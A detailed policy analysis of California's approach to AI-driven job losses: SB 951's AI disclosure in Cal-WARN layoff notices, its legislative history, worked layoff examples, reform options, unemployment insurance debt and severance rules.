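There is fairly good evidence that entry-level hiring has slowed in exposed occupations. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker, because the slowdown began around the time interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding. Neither the payroll studies nor the tracker supports the idea that AI caused mass unemployment during the periods they cover.

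The research review under item 1 was supposed to cover this literature. Newsom also asked the agencies to consider whether AI affects some demographic groups more than others, and to identify the best early warning signals. It would be particularly useful to know how the agencies weighed the conflicting Stanford and Danish findings, since LWDA's November recommendations could reasonably depend on which it found more convincing.

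Michael Bernick, a former EDD director and now an employment lawyer at Duane Morris, supported the state's decision to start by studying AI's effects on jobs. "We just don't know," he told Axios (2026).

### Turning the measures into a warning system

The measures are more informative together because EDD could respond differently to each pattern. If claims from exposed occupations rise for several months while claims from other occupations stay flat, people are probably losing existing jobs. EDD could then prepare for more claims, send job-search help to the affected regions and promote Work Sharing to employers considering layoffs.

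If young people's employment in exposed occupations falls while unemployment claims stay flat, employers have probably stopped hiring. More generous unemployment benefits would do little for graduates who do not qualify for them, so apprenticeships or subsidized first jobs would be a better fit.

If companies blame AI for more and more layoffs but unemployment claims barely rise, the state should find out why before drawing conclusions. The cuts might be happening in other states, the workers might be finding new jobs quickly, or companies might be using AI as an excuse.

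The tracker's web page does not set a level at which the state would act. The Governor's office called the tracker "an early warning system" and said it could show where people need retraining or help finding work, but did not explain how large an increase in claims would require a response, or who would have to respond and how. The state could require a formal review whenever seasonally adjusted claims from exposed occupations rise faster than other claims for three months in a row. This would produce some false alarms, but it would make it harder for officials to keep dismissing a slow increase as normal variation.

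## Giving notice of a layoff caused by AI

The Legislature passed SB 951, which amends Cal-WARN, on August 31, 2026, and Newsom signed it on September 30, seven weeks before LWDA's advice on Cal-WARN was due on November 17. Under the new law, employers must disclose in their Cal-WARN notices any job losses substantially due to AI or other automation. SB 951 does not require notice of any layoff that Cal-WARN did not already cover.

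The bill that Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced in February would have required 90 days' notice of much smaller AI layoffs, given affected workers a first chance at other jobs with the same employer, and made companies tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring. Legislators removed all of these requirements before the bill reached the governor.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor's office, 2026) describes SB 951 and the other worker laws signed that day as building on the May order. Legislators last amended SB 951 on August 21, so LWDA had almost three months to adjust its recommendations to the new wording.

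### What employers must disclose

The new duty applies to a mass layoff, relocation or termination "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions." According to the final text on GovBuddy, the notice must then include:

- the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top
- the number of layoffs substantially due to AI or automation, with the occupations and work locations
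- the job functions of the replaced workers that the technology will take over
- the category or type of technology responsible

An employer could describe its system as an AI voice agent for billing calls without naming the product or the vendor.

The list of job functions may be the most useful part. If a notice lists 40 customer service representatives, EDD learns which occupation lost jobs. If it also specifies that AI will handle refunds and password resets while people still deal with complaints, a training provider can see which skills the employer still needs. A laid-off worker might decide to retrain instead of applying for the same job at another company that is about to automate it.

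The employer sends the notice to the same workers, agencies and local officials as any other Cal-WARN notice and doesn't file a separate one for AI. It must still follow the rules on job-search help that took effect in January 2026. If it chooses to arrange help through the local board or another organization, it has 30 days from the date of the notice to do so, as EDD explained in *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

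EDD must publish a summary of the AI notices in its regular Cal-WARN reporting and a statewide summary every quarter. SB 951 sets no date for the first quarterly summary, which would cover January through March 2027 if EDD uses calendar quarters.

### When AI counts as the cause

SB 951 defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. It does not define "other automated technology," but self-checkout machines and warehouse robots would probably qualify even if they contained no AI.

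The law does not define "substantial part" either. Suppose a company lays off 60 people and a new AI system replaces six of them. If "substantial part" means a large share of the layoffs, 10% may not be enough. But California's standard jury instructions for negligence define a "substantial factor" as one that is more than remote or trivial. A court that applied this test here could decide that six jobs were enough.

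The technology also has to replace or automate jobs, so employers don't have to disclose layoffs that only help pay for AI, as some of Meta's may have done in May.

Layoffs that follow a rise in productivity are harder to classify. An AI assistant might let each of a company's 100 support agents handle twice as many calls, and the company might then lay off 50 of them. The company could argue that it has not automated anyone's position, since people still do the job. A laid-off agent could reply that the software now does half the work and has therefore replaced 50 positions. The agent has the better argument, because the disclosure is meant to reveal job losses like these, but the wording does not settle the question.

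The employer first judges whether AI caused a layoff, and it may have reasons to play down AI's role. SB 951 does not require EDD to check that judgment. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer has yet cited AI on New York's layoff-notice form, which has included a question about AI since 2025. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

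California asks for more detail than a checkbox would provide, but an employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause can omit all of that detail. The employer's statements elsewhere may be the best check on that decision. If a company tells investors that AI allowed it to cut 60 support jobs and then omits AI from its notice, the workers have good evidence against the company.

EDD could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of layoffs that do and do not qualify. The examples would not bind a court, but they would make it harder for employers to claim confusion and make the quarterly figures more consistent across companies.

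### Start and expiry

The disclosure requirement starts on January 1, 2027. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, unless they are urgent or set their own date, and the final text of SB 951 sets no later date. Giella reported that SB 951 would not take effect until July 2027. That date may come from SB 947, a law on automated firing decisions that Newsom signed the same day. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

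EDD also assumed a January start. In the spring, it warned legislators that the necessary computer changes could make January 1, 2027 "operationally infeasible," according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's May 4 analysis. The Legislature did not postpone the date. EDD's summaries may be late, but employers would still have to make the disclosures.

The notice period is 60 days, so the first layoffs affected will mostly be in March. An employer that gives notice on January 1 can lay people off starting March 2. For a layoff on February 15, it has to give notice by December 17, before the new rule starts. SB 951 has no transition rule for notices sent in 2026, so the natural reading is that the law in force on the day of the notice determines its contents. A company planning to replace workers with AI in April could avoid the disclosure by giving notice in December, although its workers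 would get more warning.

The disclosure requirement has no expiry date. Only the section on a new EDD study expires, on January 1, 2029.

### The study of hiring

EDD must report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028, on how AI affects hiring in different industries, occupations and regions. The section defines "technological cessation in hiring" as permanently ending hiring or contracting for an occupation or position at least partly because of AI or other automation. The term applies even if current workers keep their jobs.

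The Los Angeles accounting firm described earlier, which stopped recruiting graduates, would meet this definition if it had stopped for good, but not if it had skipped only one year to see how well the AI tools worked.

The report has to contain "one or more" of four things:

- recommendations on making employers give public notice when AI leads them to stop hiring for a job
- hiring trends in occupations with different levels of AI exposure
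- a summary of how businesses use AI and how this affects their hiring
- a summary of existing research

EDD could therefore comply with just a literature review, which might largely duplicate the research review that Newsom ordered for August 2026. Hiring trends by occupation would do more to fill the gap in the state's data. The recommendations could also revive a notice requirement that legislators dropped from SB 951, though the report may not arrive until the start of 2028.

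### What happens if an employer leaves AI out

SB 951 did not change Cal-WARN's thresholds, notice period or penalties, which leaves some doubt about how the AI disclosure would be enforced. The back-pay and penalty sections apply to an employer that fails to give the required notice to its workers or to public officials, and neither section mentions the disclosure. If an employer gives all the required notices on time but leaves out AI's role, a worker would have to persuade a court that an incomplete notice legally counts as no notice.

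A court might accept that argument if the omission was deliberate, since employers could otherwise ignore the new rule without penalty. But back pay compensates people for losing their jobs without warning, and these workers would have had the full 60 days' notice. A judge could reasonably hesitate to award them two months' pay because the notice left out the disclosure. A modest fine for omitting or falsifying the disclosure would have been easier to enforce.

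### A layoff of 60 people

Suppose a company has 150 full-time employees at a support center in Fresno. All of them have worked there for more than six months, and they each earn $200 a day. On April 30, 2027, the company lays off 60 of them. A new AI customer-service system is replacing 45, and the company is cutting the other 15 for budget reasons.

The 60 job losses exceed Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 in 30 days, so the company must give notice by March 1. All 60 workers are entitled to it, including the 15 whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. AI accounts for three-quarters of the layoffs, which is a substantial part on any sensible reading, so the notice must include the "technology displacement" sentence and the details of the 45 jobs. Federal law also requires notice, because the company is laying off 40% of the site's full-time workforce.

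If the company gives no notice, it owes each worker up to 60 days of back pay. Most federal courts count only working days under the federal WARN Act. If a California court did the same, 60 days would contain about 43 working days, and the company would owe $8,600 per worker, or $516,000 in total. If the court counted all 60 days at the daily rate, the total would be $720,000. Either way, the company would also owe the value of lost benefits.

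The company could also owe a civil penalty of up to $30,000, unless it paid the workers promptly. If it gave notice 30 days late, both the back pay and the maximum civil penalty would be about half as large.

If the company lays off only the 45 people whom AI is replacing, it does not have to give notice or disclose that AI was the cause, because 45 is below the threshold. In the first case, it had to disclose those 45 layoffs only because it was also cutting 15 jobs for other reasons.

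The same is true if AI replaces 49 people. With one more layoff within the 30 days, Cal-WARN would apply, and the company could owe about $430,000 in back pay, counting working days, if it failed to give notice. But closing a site that had employed at least 75 people within the past year would require notice even if only those 49 still worked there.

A company that laid off 30 people on April 30 and another 30 on June 30 would also not have to give notice under Cal-WARN, because no 30-day period would include 50 layoffs. If it laid off the second group on May 28 instead, it would have to give notice, because all 60 layoffs would fall within 30 days.

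Federal law, by contrast, generally combines smaller layoffs at the same site within 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. If the same AI system replaced both the April and June groups, the company would have difficulty showing this and would probably owe federal notice to all 60 workers. A federal notice does not have to mention AI, however, because SB 951 applies only to events that California law covers.

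| Layoffs at the Fresno site | Cal-WARN notice | AI disclosure | Federal notice | Back pay at stake, counting working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 30 days, 45 due to AI | Yes | Yes, for the 45 | Yes | $516,000 |
| 45 in 30 days, all due to AI | No | No | No | None |
| 49 in 30 days, all due to AI | No | No | No | None |
| 30 in April and 30 in June, all due to AI | No | No | Probably | Up to $516,000, under federal law |

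### How the bill shrank

SB 951 originally created a separate law, the California Worker Technological Displacement Act. According to the Senate floor analysis, the bill's main sponsor outside the Legislature was the California Federation of Labor Unions. The table follows the bill's main provisions, using the summaries of each version on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site and, for the June threshold, an attorney analysis from Reuters.

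| Provision | Introduced February 2 | Passed by the Senate May 20 | Amended June 22 | Signed September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Size of AI layoff requiring notice | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 25 workers in 30 days | 50 workers in 30 days | No separate threshold; Cal-WARN's rules apply |
| Hiring | Notice when AI reduces or ends hiring | Notice when AI ends hiring for a job | Same | EDD study |
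| First bid on the employer's other jobs | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Limits on discharge during the notice period | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Yes, unless the employer has good cause | Same | No |

The law firm Ogletree Deakins called the original threshold "notably low." It would have required an employer with 80 workers to give notice of as few as 20 AI-related job losses. Under the version the Senate passed, the Fresno company would have had to give notice in all four cases above, and workers replaced by AI could have bid first on its other jobs.

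The bill passed two Senate policy committees in April, by 3–1 and 7–2, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 5–2 on May 14, after cutting the notice period from 90 days to 60 and dropping the 25%-of-the-workforce test. Employers could then have used the same timetable for AI layoffs as for other layoffs, but workers would have had a month less to look for a job while still being paid.

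The shorter notice period did not reduce the expected cost to the state. EDD estimated that the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, and the Senate Appropriations Committee gave the same figures after its amendments. That makes sense if most of the money was for systems to receive and publish notices, which EDD would need whether employers sent them 60 or 90 days ahead. The final law may cost less because EDD no longer has to process notices about hiring, but it adds the study.

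The full Senate passed the bill 28–9 on May 20, and the Assembly had yet to vote on it when Newsom signed N-6-26 the next day. The order asks LWDA for ideas about early warning, and the bill already contained several.

The Assembly labor committee approved the 25-worker version 5–0 on June 10. Reyes raised the threshold to 50 on June 22. LegiScan lists the changes as "author's amendments," so she made them herself, but it doesn't give her reasons. The June version also covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or automation. The Fresno company would not have had to give an AI notice under that version, because AI caused only 45 of the original 60 layoffs.

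The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved the bill 11–2 on July 1, with amendments that appeared in the text the next day. The amendments dropped the separate act and moved its remaining provisions into Cal-WARN. They removed the bill's right of first bid for workers and its protection from discharge. The amended bill also no longer required school districts and community colleges to report AI-related job losses and hiring stops.

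The July version helped workers in one respect by replacing "caused in whole" with "in whole or in substantial part." Under the earlier wording, an employer could have avoided the disclosure by pointing to any other reason for a layoff, and few layoffs have only one cause.

In its analysis for the July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for the bill largely on the grounds that policymakers lacked reliable data on where and how AI was contributing to layoffs, hiring freezes and the loss of whole occupations. That is a good argument for disclosure and for the notice about hiring, but a much weaker one for a right of first bid, which would have helped individual workers without producing any data.

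The July version of the bill would still have required employers that permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI to notify EDD or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 10–3 on August 13. On August 21, legislators amended it on the Assembly floor, replacing the hiring notice with the EDD study.

Given the evidence on entry-level hiring, this was probably the biggest loss for anyone who wanted an early warning system. But the requirement would have been hard to enforce. A company can stop hiring for several reasons at once, and it may not know whether it will start again. It could call the decision a pause and never file. A regular survey of employers could cover temporary freezes without the threat of a fine.

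The Assembly passed the final version 56–15 on August 31, and the Senate agreed to the changes the same day. LegiScan gives the Senate vote as 29–10 in its history of the bill and 30–10 in its list of roll calls.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Those objections applied more strongly to earlier versions of the bill, which would have required new notices and restricted whom an employer could hire or discharge. The final law adds a few paragraphs to a notice employers already have to write, and it creates no new penalty. The remaining burdens are mostly getting legal advice on whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoff and the bad publicity that may follow if it was.

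The unions celebrated the signing of SB 951. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described it as giving workers "additional information" about AI layoffs, but its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said of the wider set of new laws that there was "clearly still work to be done." Reyes called her bill an "important first step."

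## Choices for further change to the layoff-notice law

LWDA's recommendations on Cal-WARN were due on November 17, 2026, but by early December neither the document nor a news report of its contents had been found. The changes below are options that SB 951 left open. They are not LWDA's advice, although LWDA may have considered some.

Item 2 called for "early warning data" on industry trends, but Cal-WARN captures only a small part of the job market. Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026) reports that EDD processed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers from July through November, or about 6,600 workers a month. Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI file about 49,800 unemployment claims a month. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the claims figure includes reopened claims. But even if every worker covered by a notice came from a highly exposed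 occupation, they would equal only 13% of those claims.

### New York's experience

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI in their layoff notices. On Governor Kathy Hochul's instruction, the state's Department of Labor changed its form in March 2025. Employers must now indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if they check the box, name the technology, according to the National Law Review. In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. None cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

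AI layoffs may have been rare in that period, but some very likely occurred, because employers nationwide were already citing AI for thousands of announced job cuts a month.

A more likely explanation is that employers saw no advantage in checking the box. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised this possibility two months before the form changed. A company that admits to replacing people with AI risks bad publicity and a dispute with its union.

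Employers may also have been confused. Michael Goldfarb, the attorney who dismissed the checkbox, questioned whether answering was mandatory, although *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes it as mandatory. According to Government Technology, AI is one of several reasons that employers choose from, so an employer with several reasons for a layoff might pick a more general one.

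Some AI layoffs are too small to require notice. In July 2026, the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for the loss of 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). New York's lowest threshold for a mass layoff is 25 people.

Giella repeated the figure of zero in December 2026 but said it covered the year since the change, so it may not include the most recent notices.

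### A lower threshold

Lawyers at Ogletree Deakins thought LWDA's review might lead to lower thresholds, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California AI layoff order presents new considerations for employers* (2026). The Fresno company can now replace 45 or 49 people with AI without giving notice, but a threshold of 25 layoffs would require notice in both cases.

If California copied New York's rule, the rule would not require notice for 45 layoffs at the Fresno site. New York requires notice for a layoff of 25 to 249 people only if it affects at least 33% of the employees at the site. Fresno has 150 employees, so 45 layoffs would be 30%, and even 49 would be just under 33%.

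The main objection is that more employers would have to delay small layoffs or risk owing back pay. The extra paperwork for EDD should be manageable. Because recent notices covered an average of 53 workers, and some covered hundreds, many probably already involve fewer than 50.

A lower threshold only for AI layoffs would give employers a reason to deny that AI was involved. A company laying off 45 people could avoid giving notice by blaming its budget. Applying the lower threshold to all layoffs would remove that incentive, but it would affect many employers that have not replaced anyone with AI. As a compromise, the state could require a short report to EDD for layoffs of 25 to 49 people, with no waiting period or back pay. This would give EDD data on those layoffs but would not give workers any extra warning.

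Legislators could also reconsider who counts toward the threshold. Earlier versions of SB 951 included independent contractors with at least six months' work, as well as many public employers. Companies may end contracts before they lay off employees, so a law that leaves out contractors could miss some of the first jobs lost to AI.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that contractors are fundamentally different from permanent employees. Public employers said they already had to negotiate with unions over some uses of technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) that different definitions in Cal-WARN and a separate AI law would cause confusion. Adding contractors to Cal-WARN itself would avoid that problem, but employers would then have to notify them of every covered layoff, whether or not AI was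 involved.

### Longer notice

New York generally requires 90 days' notice, and the first version of SB 951 would have done the same. An extra month on the payroll would be especially useful to people whose occupation is shrinking, since they may have to retrain. It would also give them more time to use any job-search help that their employer arranges, which may not start until halfway through a 60-day notice period.

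EDD would receive its data a month earlier, but only about layoffs that employers could foresee three months ahead. For the Fresno company's layoff of 60 people, the extra month would cost about $258,000 in wages. The company would get some work in return, but the workers might have little left to do if the AI system were already running.

If the longer period applied only to AI layoffs, the company could save that money by attributing the layoffs to its budget. New York avoids this problem by applying the same notice period whatever the cause. California would also have to raise its 60-day limit on back pay, or an employer that gave no notice would owe nothing for the third month.

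### Adding up smaller layoffs

California could replace Cal-WARN's 30-day window with the federal 90-day window. This would be fairly simple because employers with 100 or more full-time workers already have to track the longer period. The Fresno company would then have to give a California notice, including the AI disclosure, if it laid off 30 people in April and another 30 in June.

Even 90 days is short for a company that introduces AI one team at a time. Suppose the company replaces 10 people on the first of every month for ten months. No 90-day period contains more than 40 layoffs, so it could eliminate all 100 jobs without giving notice. If the law counted layoffs over 12 months, the company would reach the threshold of 50 in the fifth month.

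By then, 40 people would already have left. The company may not have known in January how many people the software would replace by October, so it would be unfair to penalize it for not warning the first group. Counting over 12 months makes more sense for reports to EDD than for advance notice.

The table applies each change separately to the Fresno site.

| Job losses due to AI | Covered now? | 25 layoffs in 30 days | 50 layoffs in 90 days | 50 layoffs in 12 months |
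|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people laid off at once | No | Yes | No | No |
| 30 laid off in April and 30 in June | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 laid off each month for ten months | No | No | No | Yes, in the fifth month |
| 60 people quit and the company does not replace them | No | No | No | No |

### Hiring freezes and unfilled jobs

Changing the layoff threshold would not help with the last case in the table, because the company lays nobody off. *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (Burns, 2026) suggests that employers examine their plans for gradual hiring cuts and attrition, since these may inform the state's review. SB 951 left the subject to EDD's study.

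In June 2026, New York legislators passed a broader reporting requirement, the AI Labor Information Act, which would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would have to report how many people AI had displaced, how many jobs they had chosen not to refill because of it and how many working hours it had cut. They would also report the jobs and hours it had added, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The Department of Labor would publish an annual analysis by industry, region and business size.

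The bill passed the Senate 38–22 and the Assembly 105–35, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Hochul had not signed it by August 27, and it is unclear whether she has acted on it since. In October, her FutureWorks Commission was preparing its own recommendations on AI and work, according to Browne's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

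Unlike the hiring notice that California dropped, an annual count would spare employers from having to decide whether they had stopped hiring permanently. But a hiring freeze that began in February 2027 might not appear in a state report until 2028.

State Senator George Borrello, who voted against the New York bill, objected to its fine of $500 a day for companies that fail to report. He also asked how anyone would know that AI was responsible. He was not sure whether using ChatGPT for marketing instead of hiring someone would count. He thought the Department of Labor should survey employers instead. A survey would cost employers less and could be quicker, but the companies with the most to hide might not respond.

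Congress is considering a national version. Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and House members from both parties followed in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile the results in a public report, according to Giella. Representative Sara Jacobs of California, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining.

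National reports could reveal layoffs that state notices might miss, such as a company eliminating 20 jobs at each of ten sites. They would also let California compare itself with other states. But as Giella describes it, the bill includes no requirement to warn workers before a layoff, so it would not replace Cal-WARN. The figures would also depend on employers to identify which job losses were related to AI.

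California could instead collect data that do not require employers to judge why jobs were lost. Employers already report each worker's wages to EDD every quarter. If they also reported the worker's occupation, EDD could see within months whether companies were hiring fewer junior accountants, for example. The records would not show whether AI or a weak economy was responsible, and every employer would have to classify its staff by occupation. For an early warning system, though, prompt data that do not identify a cause may be more useful than a late and unreliable count of AI job losses.

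### Deciding when AI is the cause

Loosening SB 951's "caused in whole" test, as legislators did in July, would probably achieve little by itself. Employers in New York should check a box if technology contributed to their layoffs, which is an easier test to meet than California's, and none did. Before the July change, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued that sole causation was "nearly impossible to establish" and pointed out that no New York employer had attributed its layoffs solely to AI, though New York does not ask about sole causes.

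Connecticut will provide another test. Giella reports that Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the job losses are connected to AI or other technological change. She gives no figures on their answers, and two months of notices would be too few to judge the law.

A numerical standard would be clearer than "substantial part." For example, California could require the disclosure when AI takes over most of the work of at least 10% of the workers being laid off. This would settle the case of six AI replacements among 60 layoffs, but not the case of the support agents whose AI assistant doubles their output, because the assistant has not taken over most of any one agent's work.

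The state could also stop asking about causes and instead ask whether the employer had introduced or expanded an AI system in the past year that performs tasks the laid-off workers used to do. Employers could answer from their purchasing and project records, and investigators could more easily prove an answer false. As AI spreads, however, almost every company laying off office workers would have to answer yes, even if it would have made the same cuts without AI. The answers would show where AI and layoffs occurred together, but researchers would still have to work out how often one led to the other.

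### Making the answers more reliable

Employers may exaggerate or play down AI's role in layoffs, depending on the audience. The Assembly committee cited a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." The same managers might be less eager to mention AI in a notice to their workers and local officials.

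UPS gave two accounts of its layoffs in early 2024. Its chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024). Both statements could be true if AI made the remaining employees more productive, so even an honest employer might struggle to complete the form.

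Audits would help catch dishonest answers. The Labor Commissioner can already examine an employer's books in a Cal-WARN investigation and issue citations to enforce the section of the Labor Code that now contains the AI disclosure. Investigators could compare a notice with the contract for the AI system, the savings managers expected from it and the company's statements to investors.

At the recent pace, EDD will process about 1,500 notices a year. If the state audited one in 20 and each audit took a week, two investigators could do the work. That might cost roughly as much as the $400,000 a year EDD expected to spend running an earlier version of SB 951. Employers would have to spend time on the audits and hand over confidential documents. Even a thorough audit could not always establish how many jobs a company would have cut without AI.

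A clearer definition would cost the state much less, since EDD could publish one with examples, but it would mainly help employers that want to comply. For other employers, the Legislature could add a fine for answers that contradict their records. A large company could easily afford a fine as small as Cal-WARN's current civil penalty, but it might care more about the publicity if the state announced the violation.

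A much larger fine for leaving out AI could make the data worse. SB 951 has no specific penalty for wrongly blaming AI, so cautious lawyers might tell their clients to include the AI disclosure in every notice. The fine should therefore apply both to leaving out AI and to wrongly blaming it, with an exception for employers that made a reasonable estimate and recorded how they reached it. Keeping that record would be the main burden for most employers.

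## Supporting workers who lose their jobs

LWDA's work on item 3, the support available to people who lose their jobs, was also due on November 17 and does not appear to be public. The options below come from existing programs, other governments and research. LWDA may or may not have recommended them.

Several of the programs Newsom named were designed for other problems. Work Sharing helps companies through a temporary slump, and CalWORKs supports low-income families with children. A 45-year-old insurance clerk who permanently lost their job to AI would rely mainly on unemployment insurance, which replaces little of a middle-class wage and is about $22 billion in debt.

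### What unemployment insurance pays

The state designed unemployment insurance to replace half of a worker's wages for up to 26 weeks, with a maximum of $450 a week, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Workers who earned more than $900 a week therefore get less than half, including many of the programmers and analysts in the occupations most exposed to AI.

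CalMatters reported in January 2025 that the maximum benefit had not changed in two decades, while rents and food prices had kept rising. A Legislative Analyst's Office (2024) chart shows that California's benefits are now among the lowest in the country relative to wages.

Raising unemployment benefits would be the simplest way to help people who lose their jobs to AI, because EDD already pays them. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who chaired the Assembly's labor committee, told CalMatters that benefits should be more generous. The main obstacle is the fund that pays for them.

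### The fund's debt

Payroll taxes on employers fund the benefits but do not cover their cost. In 2024 the state paid out $7.1 billion and took in $4.8 billion, according to a May 2025 forecast by EDD. California began borrowing from the federal government in 2020 to make up the difference. The debt stood at $21.7 billion at the end of 2025, and EDD expected it to reach $22 billion at the end of 2026 before falling to $21.4 billion a year later (CalTax, *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion*, 2026).

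Employers are slowly repaying the loan through a higher federal tax. They normally pay 0.6% on the first $7,000 of each employee's wages, or $42. The rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, or $21 per worker, for every additional year a state stays in debt. According to the American Staffing Association's *Is There Another UI Cost Reduction Waiver in California’s Future?*, the net rate for 2026 is 1.8%, which works out to $126 per worker.

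Employers had paid about $2.4 billion in extra taxes by the end of 2025. CalTax, a taxpayers' association, wrote that they "have paid" $5.97 billion, but that total includes EDD's projections for 2026 and 2027.

The state's general fund pays the interest, which will be $668 million in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*. The caucus puts the debt at $19 billion, less than EDD's forecast, possibly because the balance varies during the year. In May, Republican Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares proposed amendments to repay at least $5 billion a year from the general fund, which would have cleared the debt in four or five years. The Senate set them aside on a party-line vote.

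Without such payments, the debt will last a long time. In September 2025, two states had outstanding loans, and the U.S. Department of Labor expected one of them to finish repaying within a year. It projected that states would still owe $9.6 billion in September 2031, so on those figures most or all of that debt would be California's. A recession or a wave of AI layoffs would increase the balance.

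Legislators can still raise benefits while the fund is in debt, but raising every payment by 20% in 2024 would have added about $1.4 billion in costs and widened the gap between benefits and taxes from $2.3 billion to $3.7 billion.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2024) recommended taxing the first $46,800 of each worker's wages instead of the first $7,000. A salary of $46,800 is $900 a week, just enough to qualify for the maximum weekly benefit of $450, so employers would pay tax only on wages that the insurance covers. The $7,000 base has been the federal minimum since 1982, according to *Overdue*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). With a base this low, an employer can owe as much tax for a part-time cashier as for a software engineer, which discourages companies from hiring low-paid workers.

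A larger base would not raise more money if the state cut tax rates in proportion. The Legislative Analyst's Office therefore argued that the fund also needs substantial tax increases.

Those increases could reduce hiring. *Expanding Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, published by the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes more generous benefits, cites a 2021 study by Andrew Johnston. Using records from Florida, Johnston found that companies hired substantially fewer people after their unemployment taxes went up, but did not lay off more people or cut wages. Reduced hiring is a serious concern in California, where the best evidence of AI's effect on jobs so far is a slowdown in entry-level hiring. However, Johnston studied tax increases on individual companies that had laid people off, and a broad increase with lower rates for low-paid workers might reduce hiring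 less.

A supplement only for AI layoffs would cost much less. Paying 10,000 laid-off workers an extra $350 a week for 26 weeks would cost the state $91 million. But EDD would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff, when workers would gain from blaming AI and employers might prefer to deny it. Two people laid off from the same office on the same day could get very different benefits.

EDD may also have trouble running anything more complicated. CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* reported in August 2026 that some people could not get help with their claims. Two months earlier, the federal government had threatened to withhold administrative funds from states that failed to combat unemployment fraud, according to CapRadio's *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). Losing that money would leave EDD with fewer staff to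 process claims.

### Severance

California does not require employers to pay severance. Workers are entitled to it only under a contract, company policy or union agreement. The back pay that employers may owe under Cal-WARN is a penalty for failing to give notice, so an employer that gives the full 60 days' notice owes only final wages and unused vacation.

New Jersey requires severance for mass layoffs even when the employer gives proper notice. The rule took effect on April 10, 2023, and applies to employers with at least 100 employees nationwide, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey's Mini-WARN Act Amendments Including Mandatory Severance Now in Effect*. Each laid-off worker gets one week's pay for every full year of service. An employer that gives less than 90 days' notice owes each worker four more weeks' pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey’s Mini-WARN Act Amendment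 Expands Its Scope*.

A layoff of 50 people triggers New Jersey's rule, and Legal Services of New Jersey notes that the count covers the employer's workers throughout the state. If a company laid off 30 people in Fresno and 30 in San Diego in the same month, Cal-WARN would not apply, but a rule like New Jersey's would.

Maine also requires severance, but mainly when a large facility closes or moves. Barnes & Thornburg's *State of Employment Law* lists exceptions for workers who are fired for cause or who take a job at another of the employer's facilities. The US Supreme Court upheld Maine's law in *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), rejecting the argument that federal law on employee benefits overrode it. The court reasoned that the law required a single payment and no continuing benefit plan, so a California law with a similar design would be more likely to survive the same challenge.

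Under New Jersey's formula, the Fresno company would owe $240,000 in severance if the 60 people it laid off, who earn $1,000 a week, had worked there for an average of four full years. An extra month of notice would cost slightly more, at $258,000. Workers who find new jobs quickly would prefer the severance, because they could keep all of it and start their new jobs immediately.

The best argument for severance based on length of service is that long-serving workers tend to lose the most. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank were still earning about 25% less years later than they would have otherwise. Mandatory severance also makes employers that save money by replacing people with AI cover some of this loss.

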